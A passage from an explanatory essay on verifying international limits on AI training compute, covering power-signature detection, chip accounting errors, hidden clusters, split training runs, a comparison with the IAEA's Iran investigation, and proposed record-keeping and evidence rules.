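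Repeating samples cannot reveal a run that the developer never declared. Inspectors could instead measure the electricity use of machines they know about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a method that looks for the rhythm in a data centre's power use when its chips train a model in step. In simulations, the method caught at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of cases. Of eight hiding strategies, only varying the amount of work in each step worked well against five minutes of measurements. A full day of measurements still caught at least 87% of the runs that used this strategy. In small-scale training, it also required 93% to 267% more computing for the same result.

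*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that pass between a computing cluster and the outside world. Like a power meter, the recording equipment must be in place during the training run, so an inspector who arrives five years later can use only measurements taken at the time.

Chip inventories last longer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that they stay there. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because very few companies can make them. A later count could then show that chips were missing, but not how they had been used.

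People can also report a violation. Baker and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and the use of national intelligence. They counted the contributors that developers listed for their models and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers would also know about a secret data centre. But a government could limit a secret run to a few loyal people, and it may need fewer over time because, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

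Interviews and physical inspections could begin almost at once. Scher and Thiergart wrote that most other methods still needed years of research and development.

### How much training an accounting error could hide

Inspectors could also keep accounts of computing, much as the IAEA keeps accounts of uranium. They would estimate how many operations a country's known chips had performed and compare the total with the declared workloads. Imagine a country with a million chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, which is roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 16 million H100s by the third quarter of 2025, so a million would be a large but realistic holding. If the chips do useful work at 40% of their maximum speed for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), they perform:

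10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 1.3 × 10^28 operations

A 10% error in this total is about 1.3 × 10^27 operations, enough to hide a dozen runs of 10^26. A single run of that size is 0.8% of the total, so inspectors would need a standard error of 0.4% or less to detect it under the two-standard-error rule used earlier for uranium.

They are unlikely to get that close. Baker and colleagues write that there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing from outside measurements. A chip can compute at less than 1% or as much as about 90% of its maximum speed, depending on the task and the software.

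This can make even an honest operator look suspicious. Suppose the operator ran every declared workload at 40% of maximum speed, but inspectors think 50% was achievable. They would calculate that the declared work should have taken only 80% of the available time. At 50% speed, the other 20% would have been enough for about 3.2 × 10^27 operations, or some 30 secret runs of 10^26 operations each.

Separate accounts for each cluster would help. If the million chips are in 100 equal clusters, each performs about 1.3 × 10^26 operations a year. A 10% error in one cluster's account is only 1.3 × 10^25, so a full run of 10^26 in that cluster would be obvious. But a violator could instead take 0.8% of every cluster's capacity. If the errors in the 100 accounts are independent, they partly cancel out, and the standard error of the total falls to 1%, which is still slightly more than the hidden run.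 If the errors have a common cause, such as a wrong assumption about a particular type of chip, they do not cancel out.

The problem gets worse if dangerous models need less computing. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) gives data on the training of Anthropic's models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26 operations. A ban set at 10^26 would not have covered them, although some were among the most capable models in the world.

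IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion about national regulation. He said a 10^26 FLOP threshold could miss capable models, and that the company had been recommending 10^25 since June. With the lower limit, the 10% error in the example could hide more than a hundred prohibited runs.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities require. Nesov also noted that Anthropic had said "most", so its strongest models may have used more than 10^26 operations. This is a good reason not to assume that 10^25 is enough for every model, but a limit of 10^26 would still allow the models that needed less.

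### Hidden clusters and divided training runs

Accounts cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider finding hidden clusters the part of verification most likely to fail. They estimate that inspectors could find most clusters of at least 10,000 H100s, which draw about 10 megawatts, if nobody tried to conceal them. The main clue is large cooling equipment on a fairly small building. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hotel or hospital, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container.

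The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study using public satellite images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a determined state could also do more to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Sales records help limit the possibilities. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them, and much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

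The table shows how long a hidden cluster would need for a prohibited run, using the same chip speed and 40% efficiency as before.

| Chips in the hidden cluster | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 289 days |

Satellites can often find a cluster large enough to exceed a training limit of 10^26 FLOP quickly. They would probably miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, which could exceed a limit of 10^25 FLOP within a year.

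A violator could also split a training run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that separate groups of around 5,000 chips could carry out a large run together, and that a ban would give violators a reason to do this. Inspectors could limit the speed of connections between sites, since training requires much more traffic than answering users' questions. Baker and colleagues add that whistleblowers remain useful because a widely dispersed run is likely to involve more people.

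A training run divided among several sites would be especially hard to judge afterwards. Each site's log would record only a modest job, so investigators would have to know which sites belonged together before they could add up the computing operations. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iran when it had to decide whether separate pieces of work were a coordinated effort.

### How the evidence from Iran compares

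Most kinds of evidence in the Iran case have a rough counterpart in AI, but each comparison breaks down somewhere.

| Evidence in the Iran case | Counterpart for AI training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged studies documentation | Leaked plans, code and checkpoints | Investigators can test checkpoints by repeating the training |
| Procurement enquiries | Purchases of chips and power equipment | Chips have far more lawful uses than most items in the 2011 Annex |
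| The foreign expert and other interviews | Engineers, builders and suppliers | A large run may involve hundreds of people, though automation could reduce this |
| Computer models of an explosive device | Training code and logs | The computation itself would be the offence |
| Satellite images of Parchin | Images of data centres | They show capacity but not what the chips computed |
| Uranium particles | Logs, checkpoints and surviving models | Someone can delete them completely or copy them perfectly |
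| Uranium accounts | Computing accounts | Nobody can measure past operations again |

The last two rows matter most for judging past activity. Uranium stays measurable for decades, so the IAEA could correct its old accounts. A chip that ran a prohibited workload in 2027 and only lawful ones since may contain no trace of the prohibited one. If the developer also deleted the logs, better instruments will not recover them.

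Some traces are outside the developer's control, however. *FALC* (2026), a study of evidence in AI investigations, lists contracts, payments and usage logs that may remain when a developer has rented its hardware. An electricity company also has its own reasons for keeping bills. Such records would be harder to tamper with than the building at Parchin, which Iran controlled. But a government that owns the data centre and the power station could remove them too.

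Chips are also weaker evidence than the detonators were. A cluster of 10,000 AI chips could serve a search engine, a hospital system or a prohibited training run, and its owner could switch from one to another in an afternoon. The purchase shows that a violation was possible, which helps in deciding where to look, but it is weak evidence of what happened.

Leaked checkpoints would be better evidence than the drawings of the warhead. Investigators with a series of checkpoints, the data and the code could repeat part of the training to check whether the series was genuine. An accuser might have to carry out much of the training to forge a series that passed every test. But a genuine series proves only that someone trained the model. Investigators would still need to show who trained it and where, so they would have to ask how the source got the files.

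A surviving model would give investigators a kind of evidence that inspectors in Iran lacked, since they never saw a device. Investigators could test what the model can do and count its weights. By a common rule of thumb, a standard model's main training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. A model with 100 billion weights would need 6 × 10^24 operations for 10 trillion tokens and 6 × 10^25 for 100 trillion. If the limit were 10^25 operations, only the second total would exceed it. Investigators could not read the amount of training text directly from the weights, so they would need the training records or an estimate from the model's performance.

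A model's performance is an uncertain guide to whether its training was legal, because training methods improve. A model that required a prohibited run in 2027 might need only a permitted one in 2032, so a state could claim that it had trained an old illegal model recently and lawfully. It could also claim to have copied the model from someone else. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes fingerprinting methods that can provide evidence of whether one model derives from another. These could test the claim of copying, but not the claimed training date.

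If a ban also covered small experiments or research into better training methods, investigators would face a problem similar to that of Iran's computer modelling. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such limits, including some aimed at covert projects. But a few researchers with a small number of chips would leave little evidence that satellite images or accounting could reveal, so a finding would again depend mostly on insiders and intelligence.

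### Rules to agree on before an investigation

An AI inspectorate could define the words it uses to express confidence, such as "likely", from the start, which the IAEA did not do. However, nobody has investigated enough suspected training runs to know how reliable such judgements are. Governments could reduce this problem by running exercises in which they let a few laboratories secretly break a practice limit and ask inspectors to judge all the laboratories. They could then check how often the laboratories judged "likely" violators had broken the limit.

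Whenever inspectors report "no indications" of a prohibited run, they should also state the chance that they would have noticed one. Kimpson and colleagues give an example of this for known data centres, with detection rates for operators who hide and for those who do not. No comparable figure exists for hidden clusters, and inspectors should say so. Publishing low rates would help violators, so inspectors could give governments the exact figures in confidence and publish only a broad range, though the public would then be less able to judge the result.

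Assessments of past AI training should also give the rate of false alarms. Suppose inspectors examine 10,000 lawful workloads and one prohibited run, each lasting a day, with an 87% chance of catching the prohibited run and a 0.1% chance of a false alarm for each lawful workload. They can expect about 10 false alarms and 0.87 true ones, so only about 8% of alarms would point to a real violation. An alarm would justify further questions but not an accusation.

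Inspectors should also report what happened separately from whether it broke the agreement. For example, they could find it very likely that a particular data centre performed at least 3 × 10^26 operations for one model in 2027. A body of governments would then decide whether this was a breach and who was responsible, since the cloud provider, its customer and the state might all blame one another. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and host governments to report violations they discover, so that failing to report one would count against them.

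The main risk of this separation is that the governments give no verdict, as in 2015. An AI agreement could require them to answer "breach", "no breach" or "unable to decide" by a fixed date. They might still choose "unable to decide" for political reasons, but that would be harder to present as an acquittal.

None of this is much use without records. An agreement could oblige developers to keep their checkpoints, code, data order and chip logs for, say, ten years. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that verifiable records might later show which training techniques a developer had used. Inspectors could re-examine old records with better methods, as the IAEA did with old uranium. Baker and colleagues think this prospect might deter some violators.

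Developers would object that stored weights are a target for thieves and that training data can contain private information. Because of the privacy concern, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping some sensitive data for perhaps only a few days, which would make a later investigation much harder. A partial solution is to store a hash of each file with an independent body on the day of training. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. It reveals almost nothing about the contents, but it can prove years later that a checkpoint is the original and existed on that date. A deleted file cannot be restored from its hash, so developers would have to keep at least the checkpoints and code themselves, under strict security.

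Such a system could begin before any treaty. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it divides its computing among uses, and plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems. These are voluntary steps by one company, which can choose what to measure and when to stop. Still, Baker found that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, which had accustomed governments to inspections.

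The agreement should also say in advance what happens when records are missing. No such rule existed for the work at Parchin. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in its own right. For unclear cases, they propose a series of steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the chips, and partial penalties.

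Missing records are weak evidence of guilt when deletion is normal. Developers delete checkpoints to save space, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* warns that a provider may replace or retire a model before investigators arrive. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state is guilty, that 90% of guilty states would delete their records, and that 30% of innocent states would routinely do the same. Learning that the records were deleted would then raise the probability of guilt to 75%. If a clear duty to keep records cut deletion among innocent states to 3%, the same discovery would raise the probability of guilt to 97%.

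A light penalty for missing records would not deter a state that had carried out a prohibited run from withholding the records, since it would rather accept the penalty than hand over proof. A heavy penalty would be unfair to a developer that lost a few logs in a fire. The penalty could therefore depend on how much computing the missing records covered, since a gap of 10^27 operations could hide ten runs of 10^26 operations each, while a gap of 10^23 could not hide even one.
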